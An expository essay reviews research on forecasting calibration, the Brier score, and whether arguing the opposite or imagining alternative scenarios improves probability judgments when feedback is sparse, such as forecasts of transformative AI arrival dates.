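# Whether Considering Alternative Scenarios Improves Calibration When Feedback Is Sparse

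## Calibration, overconfidence and the role of feedback

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. Most people who take calibration tests fall short of this, usually because they are overconfident, meaning that they are right less often than their stated probabilities imply. Common advice is to consider alternatives before settling on a number, either by arguing against one's own forecast or by working out other ways events could unfold.

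Considering alternative scenarios improves a forecaster's calibration only if it brings her probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. It may change her judgment without making her less confident, or make her less confident without improving her calibration. These effects are very hard to tell apart when outcomes come late or only once, as with the date at which AI transforms the economy, because there is little or nothing to check the probabilities against.

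### Reading a calibration curve

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed seventy years of tests and defined calibration over the long run. If only 70% of the statements to which someone gives an 80% probability are true, she is overconfident, and if 95% are true, she is underconfident. A single false statement doesn't show that she is miscalibrated, since a statement with a 70% chance of being true should turn out false fairly often. But if she gave 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 were true, her probabilities would plainly be wrong.

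To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups many such answers by stated probability (60% to 69%, for example), calculates the share of correct answers in each group, and plots that share against the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal, and overconfidence gives a curve below it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, write that on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, people are typically right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, about 75% of the time when they say 90%, and about 80% of the time when they say they are certain.

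Overconfidence can be measured as the average stated probability of being right minus the share of right answers. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues recount, psychology students looked at personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judged whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical case. They were 78% confident on average and 70% correct, so they were overconfident by 8 points. On the easy profiles, however, Oskamp's judges, both students and clinicians, were underconfident, with 83% confidence and 87% correct. Lowering their confidence on every profile would therefore have improved calibration on the hard cases but worsened it on the easy ones.

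The curve means something different when people give the probability of a named event, such as rain, on the full scale from 0 to 100%. A curve entirely below the diagonal then shows that the forecaster gives the event too high a probability. Weather forecasters in Salt Lake City showed roughly this pattern in 1951. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect that they were hedging, because the public minds a false forecast of rain less than being caught in rain without warning. Overconfident forecasters instead give low probabilities that are too low and high probabilities that are too high.

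### The Brier score and its three parts

Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be almost perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. She lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

The Brier score is sensitive to both. For N forecasts, with p the stated probability and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared error:

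$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group, and write n for the size of group k, P for its stated probability, o with a subscript k for the share of its events that happened, and o alone for the share across all forecasts. Then

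$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(P_k-\bar{o}_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2+\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first term, called calibration, actually measures miscalibration, so zero is ideal. The formula subtracts the second term, resolution, so higher resolution is better. The third term, variability, depends on the events and not on the forecaster's skill. For example, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

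Ten invented forecasts show how one part of the score can improve while another worsens. Ten incumbents stand for re-election and five win. A forecaster gives five of them a 90% chance, and four of those win. She gives the other five a 10% chance, and one wins. The frequency of wins in each group differs from her stated probability by 0.1, so the calibration term is 0.1², or 0.01. The two frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, each differ from the overall rate of 0.5 by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09. Variability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Her score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

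Suppose a colleague urges a forecaster to consider how each of ten races could go the other way, and doing so leads her to change all ten forecasts to 50%.

| Forecasts | Calibration term | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90%, five at 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| All ten at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five at 80%, five at 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

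Her forecasts are now perfectly calibrated but worthless. The last row shows the result the colleague should have hoped for, in which she keeps her view of who is likely to win and reduces only her excess confidence.

Moving every forecast to 50% does not always raise the score, though. Had her picks been worse, with three winners in the 90% group and two in the 10% group, her original score would have been 0.33, and moving to 50% would have improved it to 0.25. So a technique that only makes people more cautious can improve both the calibration and the Brier score of badly overconfident forecasters, even if they understand the question no better than before. This is a good reason to ask for resolution as well whenever an experiment reports a gain. Zhu and Ebert add the practical reason that a statistician can correct poor calibration afterwards, but the correction cannot supply missing resolution.

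*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) adds the squared errors for an event and for its non-occurrence, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what the formula above gives. The split also needs reasonably large groups. If every forecast has a unique probability, each group holds one event, its frequency is 0 or 1, and the terms reflect luck as much as skill.

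### Calibration for ranges and dates

Forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level usually take the form of an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the arrival date. People often shorten it to a range, such as "80% likely between 2032 and 2065". If a forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of many such ranges should contain the true value. If the ranges are central, one outcome in ten should fall before the early end and one in ten after the late end. The probability after the late end includes the chance that AI never reaches that level. Any such distribution can also be turned into yes-or-no forecasts, such as the probability of arrival by 2040, and those can be scored instead.

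People give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Moore and Healy call this overprecision in *Trouble With Overconfidence* and report that ranges people are 90% confident in contain the true value less than half the time.

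Lack of data only partly explains overconfidence. In a 1973 study by Brown, 31 people gave ranges for 14 quantities with the historical record in front of them. To forecast the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they had its quarterly values from 1962 onwards. Yet 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest value in the record would have contained the true value. Soll, Palley and colleagues offer an explanation consistent with these results in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. Their participants had a fair idea of how much the quantities varied, but failed to allow for their own ignorance of where the distribution lay. For example, someone may know that daily temperatures in a foreign city vary by 15 degrees but forget that she could be wrong about the average.

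The wording of the request also affects how overconfident people appear, so part of their apparent overconfidence may come from the question. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) cites work by Soll and Klayman in which people who gave a single 80% range were more overconfident than people who gave its lower and upper bounds separately, each with 90% confidence.

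Forecasters can give well-calibrated ranges. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) worked with four experienced forecasters at the Denver weather office. Two of them built each range in steps. They first chose the temperature that the day's high or low was equally likely to fall above or below, then the values that split each half into equally likely parts, and so on outwards. Over 132 forecasts, their 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45.5% of the time and their 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. The 50% ranges were also fairly narrow, averaging about 6 degrees Fahrenheit, against almost 15 for ranges taken from past records for the month. The probabilities that the other two forecasters gave for ranges of fixed width were considerably too high. With only two forecasters using each method, it is hard to say whether the method or the forecasters made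 the difference.

### What feedback does for a forecaster

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, probably because they find out every day how they did. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide in 1967 and 1968. For the period immediately ahead, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only 3 percentage points on average, across more than 16,800 forecasts. Murphy attributed this partly to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities. Mellers and colleagues name expert bridge players and racetrack bettors as two more well-calibrated groups. Both groups also get clear and repeated feedback.

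Experiments partly support the view that feedback improves calibration. Adams and Adams (1958) had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. Thirteen of the 14 improved, and the average error fell by 48%; among six people who saw no curves, it grew by 36%. In Oskamp's study, one kind of feedback improved students' accuracy and another lowered their confidence, and both narrowed the gap between the two. He gave half of the students rules for reading the patient profiles and told them which answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other half studied their own calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

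With feedback, people's calibration seems to improve quickly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions, and nearly all the improvement came after the first. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Experience in a field does not guarantee good calibration either. One expert predicted the attendance of 175 film showings over more than a year and learned every result, but improved only in the first few days. In a weather-forecasting study, 28 participants gave probabilities for unfamiliar quantities, including average temperatures four and five days ahead, and Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the true values fell outside the participants' 98% ranges.

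Someone who forecasts rain daily can check about 365 forecasts a year against a rain gauge, each within a day or so, but someone who in 2026 gives a 60% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives by 2050 may wait 24 years to check one. People may then disagree about whether the forecast came true, because "on the scale of the industrial revolution" is open to interpretation. Rain forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Hartford, Connecticut, whether forecasters looked well calibrated depended on whether a trace of less than a hundredth of an inch counted as rain.

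Feedback is sparse when outcomes arrive too late, too rarely or too ambiguously for a forecaster to learn from them. Sparse feedback also rules out statistical recalibration, because correcting a forecaster's estimates requires a record of their past errors. A record on short-term questions is a partial substitute at best, because calibration training transfers poorly.

### Techniques that need no outcomes

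Considering alternative scenarios is appealing because forecasters can do it without knowing outcomes, even for an event decades away. The advice to consider alternatives covers several exercises that involve different tasks.

A forecaster who argues the opposite writes down reasons why her favoured answer may be wrong before she states a probability, as Koriat and colleagues' participants did. A forecaster who explains a second outcome constructs a rival scenario, a causal account of how something other than the expected result could happen. In a premortem, a planning team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes an account of how it failed. In scenario planning, a group describes several different futures and examines its decisions against each, often without assigning any of them a probability. Training programmes can combine these elements. The scenario training of Mellers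 and colleagues taught people to generate new futures and consider more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change.

There are four competing views on considering alternative scenarios. Those who recommend it as a cure for overconfidence hold that people neglect the evidence against their favoured answer, and that making them look for it lowers their confidence to the right level. Critics answer that explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely, so a forecaster who writes several scenarios may assign too high a probability to each. A third group accepts that overconfidence is real but favours other remedies: base rates (how often such things happened in comparable past cases), training with feedback, averaging several estimates, or better questions. Many scenario planners aim to prepare for more than one future rather than to improve probabilities,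 so they consider a Brier score the wrong test of their work.

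## The case that arguing the opposite corrects overconfidence

People who recommend arguing the opposite claim that we search our memories mainly for facts that support the answer we already lean towards. Someone asked whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome, for example, will probably lean towards one answer within seconds and then look for facts that support it. She usually finds some, since even a wrong answer tends to have some facts in its favour, and the more she finds, the surer she feels. If no opposing facts come to mind, she takes that as a good sign, though it means little because she hasn't looked properly for them.

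On this view, people are overconfident because they look for reasons on only one side, even when they know enough to judge the question well. Arguing the opposite makes them look for reasons on the other side too.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) presents confirmation bias as a common explanation of overconfidence and suggests that it partly explains misjudgments before the Iraq war. After the Bush administration promoted the idea that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, observers looked for evidence that confirmed it and gave that evidence too much weight.

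A different explanation for overconfidence is that people have a decent sense of how sure they are but translate it badly into numbers. Someone might write 90% whenever she feels "fairly sure", although she is right less often than that. She would need feedback on her numbers, and thinking harder about each question wouldn't help her.

### Writing down reasons for and against

Koriat and colleagues tested the memory explanation on 73 volunteers and analysed the answers of 68. Each volunteer answered ten general-knowledge questions in the ordinary way, choosing one of two answers and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For ten more questions of similar difficulty, they first filled in a grid with every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. They then chose an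 answer and gave a probability. Each question took about three minutes.

Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, and the calibration term of the Brier score fell from .022 to .005, where zero is perfect. Nobody had told the participants which answers were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got about as large an improvement from training with feedback, which reduced overconfidence from 6.3 points to 2.0 on questions of comparable difficulty.

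Koriat and colleagues scored every answer against the truth, so their result shows a gain in calibration and not just a change in the confidence people reported. Nearly two thirds of the drop in overconfidence came from better answers, which is more than the usual description of the technique suggests. The share of right answers rose by 4 points, from 62.9% to 66.9%, while average confidence fell by only 2.3 points, from 72.0% to 69.7%. However, the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

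The Brier score improved from .246 to .209. Saying 50% every time would have scored .25, so the participants' ordinary probabilities were barely more useful than that. Resolution doubled, from .009 to .018, but this change was not significant either. There is no sign that people became better calibrated by no longer trying to distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. More of their probabilities were 50% and fewer were 100%, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers to which they assigned 90% or more.

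Everyone answered the ordinary questions before the ones with the grid, so they may simply have improved with practice. The grid also mixed reasons of every kind, so it was unclear which kind had helped. Koriat and colleagues therefore ran a simpler experiment with 200 people, who each answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and 30 with a short writing task. In the writing task, after choosing an answer, some people wrote the best reason for it, some wrote the best reason against it, and others wrote one of each. They then gave a probability. Calibration did not improve steadily from one set of ten questions to the next within either half, so practice probably doesn't explain the gain from the grid.

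The table gives each figure first for the ordinary questions, then for the questions with written reasons. The top row shows the grid experiment.

| What people wrote | Share correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | .022 → .005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | .020 → .018 |
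| One contrary reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | .015 → .009 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | .012 → .006 |

Writing a contrary reason improved calibration significantly, though the 2.2-point fall in overconfidence was not significant. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, which makes sense if people look for supporting reasons anyway. That result also counts against the idea that extra effort of any kind would have helped.

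The group that wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly, but its calibration term fell by .006, as much as in the group that wrote only contrary reasons. Koriat and colleagues tested each group against its own ordinary answers and did not test the groups against one another. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that contrary reasons alone work better than one reason of each kind, though people often cite it as showing that only contrary reasons work.

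A further group of 44 people wrote one reason for each possible answer before choosing, and they didn't improve either. The researchers guess that a single supporting reason is enough to set the direction of a person's thinking. When people wrote both a supporting and a contrary reason, the contrary one was often just a doubt about the supporting one and seldom an independent fact.

People also found contrary reasons hard to write. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 paid volunteers only for reasons against their own answers, but 11 of them, or one in six, wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A forecaster working alone could easily make the same mistake without noticing. The figures in the table leave those 11 out, but the gain in calibration was still significant with them included.

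### Weighing evidence or feeling less sure

In the grid experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason people wrote for their chosen answer (a correlation of .66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−.02) or of the first reason for the other answer (.00). This fits the memory explanation badly. If people became better calibrated because they took contrary evidence into account, they should have been less confident after writing a strong objection than after writing a weak one.

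Koriat and colleagues reply that having to look for contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, though they still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. This would reconcile the results. But it also suggests that the exercise does less to correct how people search for reasons than to make them more cautious overall, which would help only those who start out overconfident.

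The rise in accuracy suggests that people weighed the evidence better, since a general warning wouldn't lead anyone to a better answer. But the rise was not significant in either experiment, so people may have just trusted themselves less.

Lord, Lepper and Preston provide better evidence that a warning is not enough. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), they ran two experiments on biases other than overconfidence. One examined people's tendency to accept new evidence on social issues when it suits their views and criticize it when it doesn't. The other examined their tendency, when testing an impression of someone's personality, to look for signs that the impression is right. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, and others worked with materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair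 and unbiased as possible.

This also helps address a common concern about such experiments, that participants work out what the experimenter wants and supply it. An instruction to be unbiased makes the experimenter's wishes plainer than an instruction to consider the opposite, yet it worked less well. However, Lord and colleagues compared people given different instructions and did not check probabilities against outcomes. Their results suggest that instructions can lead people to treat evidence more evenly, which may or may not make their probabilities more accurate.

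### From general knowledge to forecasts

Arguing the opposite is unusually well suited to general-knowledge questions, because the answer already exists and a participant may have half-forgotten facts that would help her find it. A forecaster may have no such facts to recall, because much of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet.

Stephen Hoch's *Counterfactual reasoning and accuracy in predicting personal events* (1985) is closer to forecasting, since it deals with what people expect to happen in their own lives. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, list it with Koriat and colleagues' paper among the studies in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence. Overconfidence can only be measured against what happened, so Hoch's work bears on calibration, unlike much of the later research. However, people predicting their own futures can search a lot of private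 information that they don't have about a war or a new technology. In a later study, lawyers wrote down reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, and their calibration did not improve.

Direct replications of Koriat and colleagues' experiments seem to be scarce, even though psychologists have repeated many other classic studies with larger samples since 2020. The best-known result in favour of the technique therefore still comes largely from a few hundred volunteers in Oregon in the late 1970s. The gain from the grid was large, but the gain from a single contrary reason, which is closer to how most people apply the advice, was small enough to make a large replication worthwhile.

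### Explaining a second outcome

Many forecasting questions have no single opposite. If seven teams are competing for a title and one of them loses, any of the other six could win. Psychologists have therefore also studied what happens when people explain why a second outcome might occur.

In most of these experiments, participants first explain how some outcome could come about, which leads them to give it a higher probability than people who explained nothing. They then explain a different outcome, and the experimenter checks whether this bias, called the explanation effect, has gone away. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, credit Craig Anderson with the first explicit test, in 1982. His participants read invented records of firefighters and explained why risk-takers would make either better or worse firefighters. Explaining the reverse relationship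 afterwards reduced the bias significantly, although people still leaned towards whatever they had explained first. Describing both relationships before seeing any records worked equally well.

Hirt and Markman compared three possible explanations for why a second explanation helps. A person who has explained two outcomes might place her judgment halfway between them. Or arguing both ways might confuse her so much that she picks the middle of the scale to show she is uncertain. Hirt and Markman expected a third process, in which explaining a second outcome makes her realise that the event is less predictable than she thought. She then imagines further outcomes without being asked, and bases her judgment on how easily each one comes to mind.

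These processes are almost impossible to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, because they can all produce a judgment near the middle. Hirt and Markman therefore reused Anderson's firefighter example with three possible relationships between risk-taking and success: positive, negative and none. They analysed data from 307 students, some of whom explained one relationship, some explained two, and some explained nothing. The average estimate of the correlation was .65 among students who explained only a positive relationship, −.17 among those who explained only a negative one, and .32 among those who explained nothing.

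Students who explained any two relationships gave average estimates between .26 and .33, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. This suggests they weren't averaging the two, since students who explained "negative" and "none" would then have given lower estimates than those who explained "positive" and "none". They didn't seem confused either, because their estimates weren't at the middle of the scale and they didn't report less confidence in them. When they justified their estimates, they were as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had. This fits the idea that they went on to consider further possibilities.

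The experiment is much less encouraging as evidence about calibration, though. Hirt and Markman built the records to contain no relationship, with two risky and two cautious answers from each firefighter. The records therefore supported an estimate of zero, but the students who explained two relationships estimated about .3, the same as those who explained nothing. The second explanation only undid the error that the first had added. This matters for a forecaster who hasn't already talked herself into one scenario, because she has no such error to undo.

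### Does the alternative have to be different?

A further experiment raises a problem for the memory explanation. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students a description of two fictional high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. The students explained why one team might win, either narrowly or convincingly. Some then explained a second result, which in some cases had the same team winning by a different margin.

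Explaining a second outcome removed the bias even though Medway won in both. On a scale in standard deviations, where higher numbers favour Medway, students who explained only a convincing Medway win averaged 0.40. Those who explained both a convincing and a close Medway win averaged 0.10, which was not significantly different from the −0.17 of students who explained nothing. Yet their memory of the description still favoured Medway. Of the facts they recalled that favoured one team, 69% favoured Medway, compared with 62% among students who had explained nothing.

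So the students' judgments became more balanced while the evidence they could recall did not. If arguing the opposite works by bringing contrary evidence to mind, explaining two Medway wins shouldn't have helped. Perhaps it helps to be reminded that things could turn out differently, whether or not any new evidence comes to mind. Both accounts may be right about different tasks, since recalling a page of football statistics isn't much like searching one's memory for the Sabines. The game was fictional, so there was no result to show whose predictions were better.

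### The alternative has to be plausible

A person can't choose just any alternative. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman asked 115 people who followed baseball for the probability that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division that season. Everyone first read about all seven teams. Most participants then explained how the Expos might win, and some of these went on to explain how another team might win.

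| What people explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| Expos only | 68.6% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The Cardinals and Cubs were respectable contenders, but the Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, and explaining how they might win did not significantly change people's confidence in the Expos. The technique worked just as well when participants picked the rival themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who has to use it without an experimenter to supply the alternatives. Hirt and Markman also cite a 1994 study by Derek Koehler, in which people who generated their own hypotheses before predicting considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who only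 evaluated a hypothesis they were given.

The researchers compared the groups' forecasts with one another, not with the season's actual result. A single season couldn't have shown much about calibration anyway, because everyone was forecasting the same event. Even the forecasts of people who had explained nothing look too high. On average, these participants ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly ahead of the Expos. If they had given the Phillies the same 46% as the Expos, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams. As with the firefighters, bringing forecasts back to the comparison group's level doesn't necessarily make them sensible.

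Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the test with 228 students and a basketball division in which the Portland Trail Blazers were the favourites. When students who explained a Portland win also explained a win by the Los Angeles Lakers, a consistently strong team, their estimates of Portland's chances fell back to about the level of students who had explained nothing. Students who explained a win by the consistently awful Los Angeles Clippers as well as a Portland win gave Portland a higher chance than those who had explained only a Portland win. Presumably they struggled to think of any way the Clippers could win, which made them more confident in Portland.

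A forecaster who argues against herself using a feeble alternative may end up more confident than if she hadn't tried, and she is likely to feel that she has been open-minded. It isn't always obvious which alternatives are feeble. In sport, past results and expert opinion give a fairly objective guide, but Litchfield and Fan point out that psychologists have not really established what makes an alternative plausible in other domains. For an event with no close precedent, deciding which outcomes are plausible is a large part of the forecasting problem.

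### When ten reasons are worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that listing more alternatives did less to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Their students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

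In one of the two experiments, 79 students estimated the probability they would have given the war's reported result if they hadn't been told it. Students who didn't know the result averaged 48.3%. Those who knew it but listed no alternatives averaged 58.2%, showing the ordinary hindsight bias. Students who had to list ten ways the war could have gone differently averaged 68.0%, so the exercise made them more convinced that the result was predictable.

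Sanna and colleagues think this happened because the task was difficult. Few people can easily come up with ten ways for the Gurkhas to beat the British, and students who ran out of ideas may have concluded that few existed. The more difficult they rated the task, the higher the probability they gave to the reported result. Schwarz had seen something similar in 1991, when people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only six.

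The evidence is weak for the common claim that listing two alternatives is the version that works. Students who listed two gave 54.3%, which was not significantly different from the 58.2% of those who listed nothing or the 48.3% of those who didn't know the result. Hirt and colleagues later overstated this finding by describing it as a significant reduction in hindsight bias. With only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and its results need independent confirmation before anyone treats them as a rule about how many alternatives to list.

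A follow-up suggests that the effect of listing many alternatives depends on how people explain the difficulty of doing so. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz had people list 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 felt hard and increased hindsight bias, but the bias tended to shrink among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. If this holds for forecasts, a forecaster who can't think of a fourth objection might benefit from asking whether she knows enough about the subject to find one.

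None of this measures calibration. There is no correct probability of a Gurkha victory to compare the students' answers with, and looking back on a known result is a different task from predicting an unknown one. The results are also hard to reconcile with Koriat and colleagues' experiment, in which people visibly struggled to write even one contrary reason but still became better calibrated. One possible explanation is that Koriat and colleagues set no large quota. In the grid experiment, people listed as many reasons as they could find and averaged only about three per question, so they never had to keep searching for a tenth.

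### Carrying the habit over to other questions

A forecaster can't argue the opposite on every question, so it would be useful if practising on one made her more open-minded about others. Hirt and colleagues tested this in the same basketball experiment. After explaining a Portland win, some students named either two or eight competitors that had a real chance of beating the favourite in a different contest, before estimating Portland's chance of winning. The other contest was either a football championship or a vote on the best television sitcom, with *M\*A\*S\*H* as the favourite.

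The effect depended on how students felt about ambiguity and disorder. Those who were fairly comfortable with both gave Portland a lower probability after naming two competitors than after naming eight, whether the exercise was about football or sitcoms. Among students with a strong preference for order and predictability, the exercise had no significant effect on the Portland forecast. For the football and sitcom contests, naming eight competitors lowered these students' probability for the favourite more than naming two did. They seem to have relied on how many rivals they had named rather than how hard it was to name them. The advice to list only a few alternatives might therefore be wrong for people with this preference, who least like considering alternatives.

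The evidence for transfer is also weaker than it looks. Hirt and colleagues compared students who had named two competitors with students who had named eight, but not with students who had explained a Portland win and named none. Naming two may have made students more open-minded about Portland, or naming eight may have made them less so. As in the baseball study, the researchers did not compare the forecasts with how the season turned out, so a lower probability for Portland was not necessarily more accurate.

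In all of these contests the students could see a list of competitors, but many real forecasters have to work out the possibilities for themselves. Litchfield and Fan gave people a short case about theft by employees at a fast-food chain, with no list of causes or solutions to choose from. People who produced more than one explanation gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to put off acting while they looked for information. But some people felt that having several good explanations meant they didn't need any more data.

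## The case that imagining scenarios inflates probabilities

Hirt and Markman used a second explanation to undo the explanation effect. Critics of scenario writing worry more about the effect itself, since a forecaster who writes five scenarios to keep an open mind could assign too high a probability to each.

### Explaining or imagining one outcome

Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated the explanation effect in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977). People read a patient's case history and explained an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. Some believed the event had happened until the researchers said they had made it up, while others knew from the start that it was hypothetical. In both groups, people gave the event a higher probability if they had explained it.

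The researchers assigned each person an event to explain, so having explained a suicide was no evidence that the patient was suicidal. People with the same case history still gave different probabilities. Even those who learned that the event was invented seem to have retained the reasons they had found for it.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that imagining an event made people think it more likely, even without a causal story to explain it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship, and those who imagined a good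 season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game. Some students in each experiment also explained the event they had imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions.

Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When Tversky and Kahneman described this heuristic in 1973, one of their examples was someone who estimates a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways he might lose support, which is a form of imagining scenarios. If Carroll is right, vividly picturing the defeat could raise that person's estimate even if it gave her no new reason to expect him to lose.

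Carter won the election, so the students assigned to imagine his victory made the better forecast, but the experimenter could just as easily have assigned them to imagine Ford winning. Imagining an outcome can make a forecast more or less accurate, and a single election isn't enough to show which is more common.

Imagining a good season did not, however, change the students' predictions of the football team's record. This is odd, since a team more likely to reach a major bowl should also be likely to win more games. Perhaps the students started from the previous year's record, so imagining a good season did less to shift their predictions. If so, forecasters who start from a definite number may be less affected by imagining scenarios than those who don't.

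Gregory and colleagues also found an effect outside the laboratory in a 1982 study, in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. But imagining the service may have made them want it more, so the result doesn't necessarily show that imagining an event makes people overestimate its probability. Later experiments on personal events suggest that imagining the same event repeatedly makes it seem even more likely, which is a concern for anyone who spends weeks refining one scenario.

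### Support theory

The explanation effect concerns one outcome at a time, but scenario writers often divide an outcome into several ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an account of what this does to probabilities. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

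$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Suppose someone is estimating the probability that a country will break up rather than survive. If break-up has a support of 1 and survival has 4, she gives break-up 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. She then reads a list of three ways it could break up: a province secedes after a referendum, a debt crisis splits the federation, or a border region joins a neighbour. The phrase "break-up" had not brought all of these to mind, so the list has more support than the phrase did. If the three routes have a total support of 2, she now gives break-up 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, even though she has learned nothing from the list that she couldn't have worked out herself.

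Replacing a general outcome with a list of specific ones is called unpacking, and it can raise the probability of either outcome. If she also lists the ways the country could hold together, and this doubles the support for survival to 8, the probability of break-up falls back to 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. A balanced set of scenarios therefore need not distort her forecast, but real sets are probably lopsided, because it's much easier to write an interesting story about a country falling apart than about one that holds together for another decade.

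Judging the routes one at a time can push the total above 100%. Suppose each of the three routes has a support of two thirds, and she compares each with "anything else". She thinks mainly of survival when she considers "anything else", so its support is about 4. Each route then gets about 14%, and the three together get 43%. If she still gives survival its original 80%, her probabilities add up to 123%.

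People make this kind of error in experiments, giving a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes". The longer wording might hint that heart disease and cancer are common, so Tversky and Koehler ran a test without such a hint. They had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford University made the same error when they judged the case of a woman admitted to an emergency room.

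People overestimate the total probability more when a list names more possibilities. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which people judged the probabilities of possible diagnoses for three patients. Some saw two named diagnoses and "other", and some saw a longer list that spelled out what "other" contained. The totals exceeded 100% for all three patients with either list, and were higher with the longer one. It made no difference whether people answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that showed both.

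Support theory predicts no such excess when there are only two possibilities, because people then compare each with the other. Average judgments of two opposite outcomes do usually add up to about 100%, but there are exceptions. In a 1999 study by Macchi and colleagues, one group judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and another judged the probability of the reverse. The two groups' average answers added up to less than 100%.

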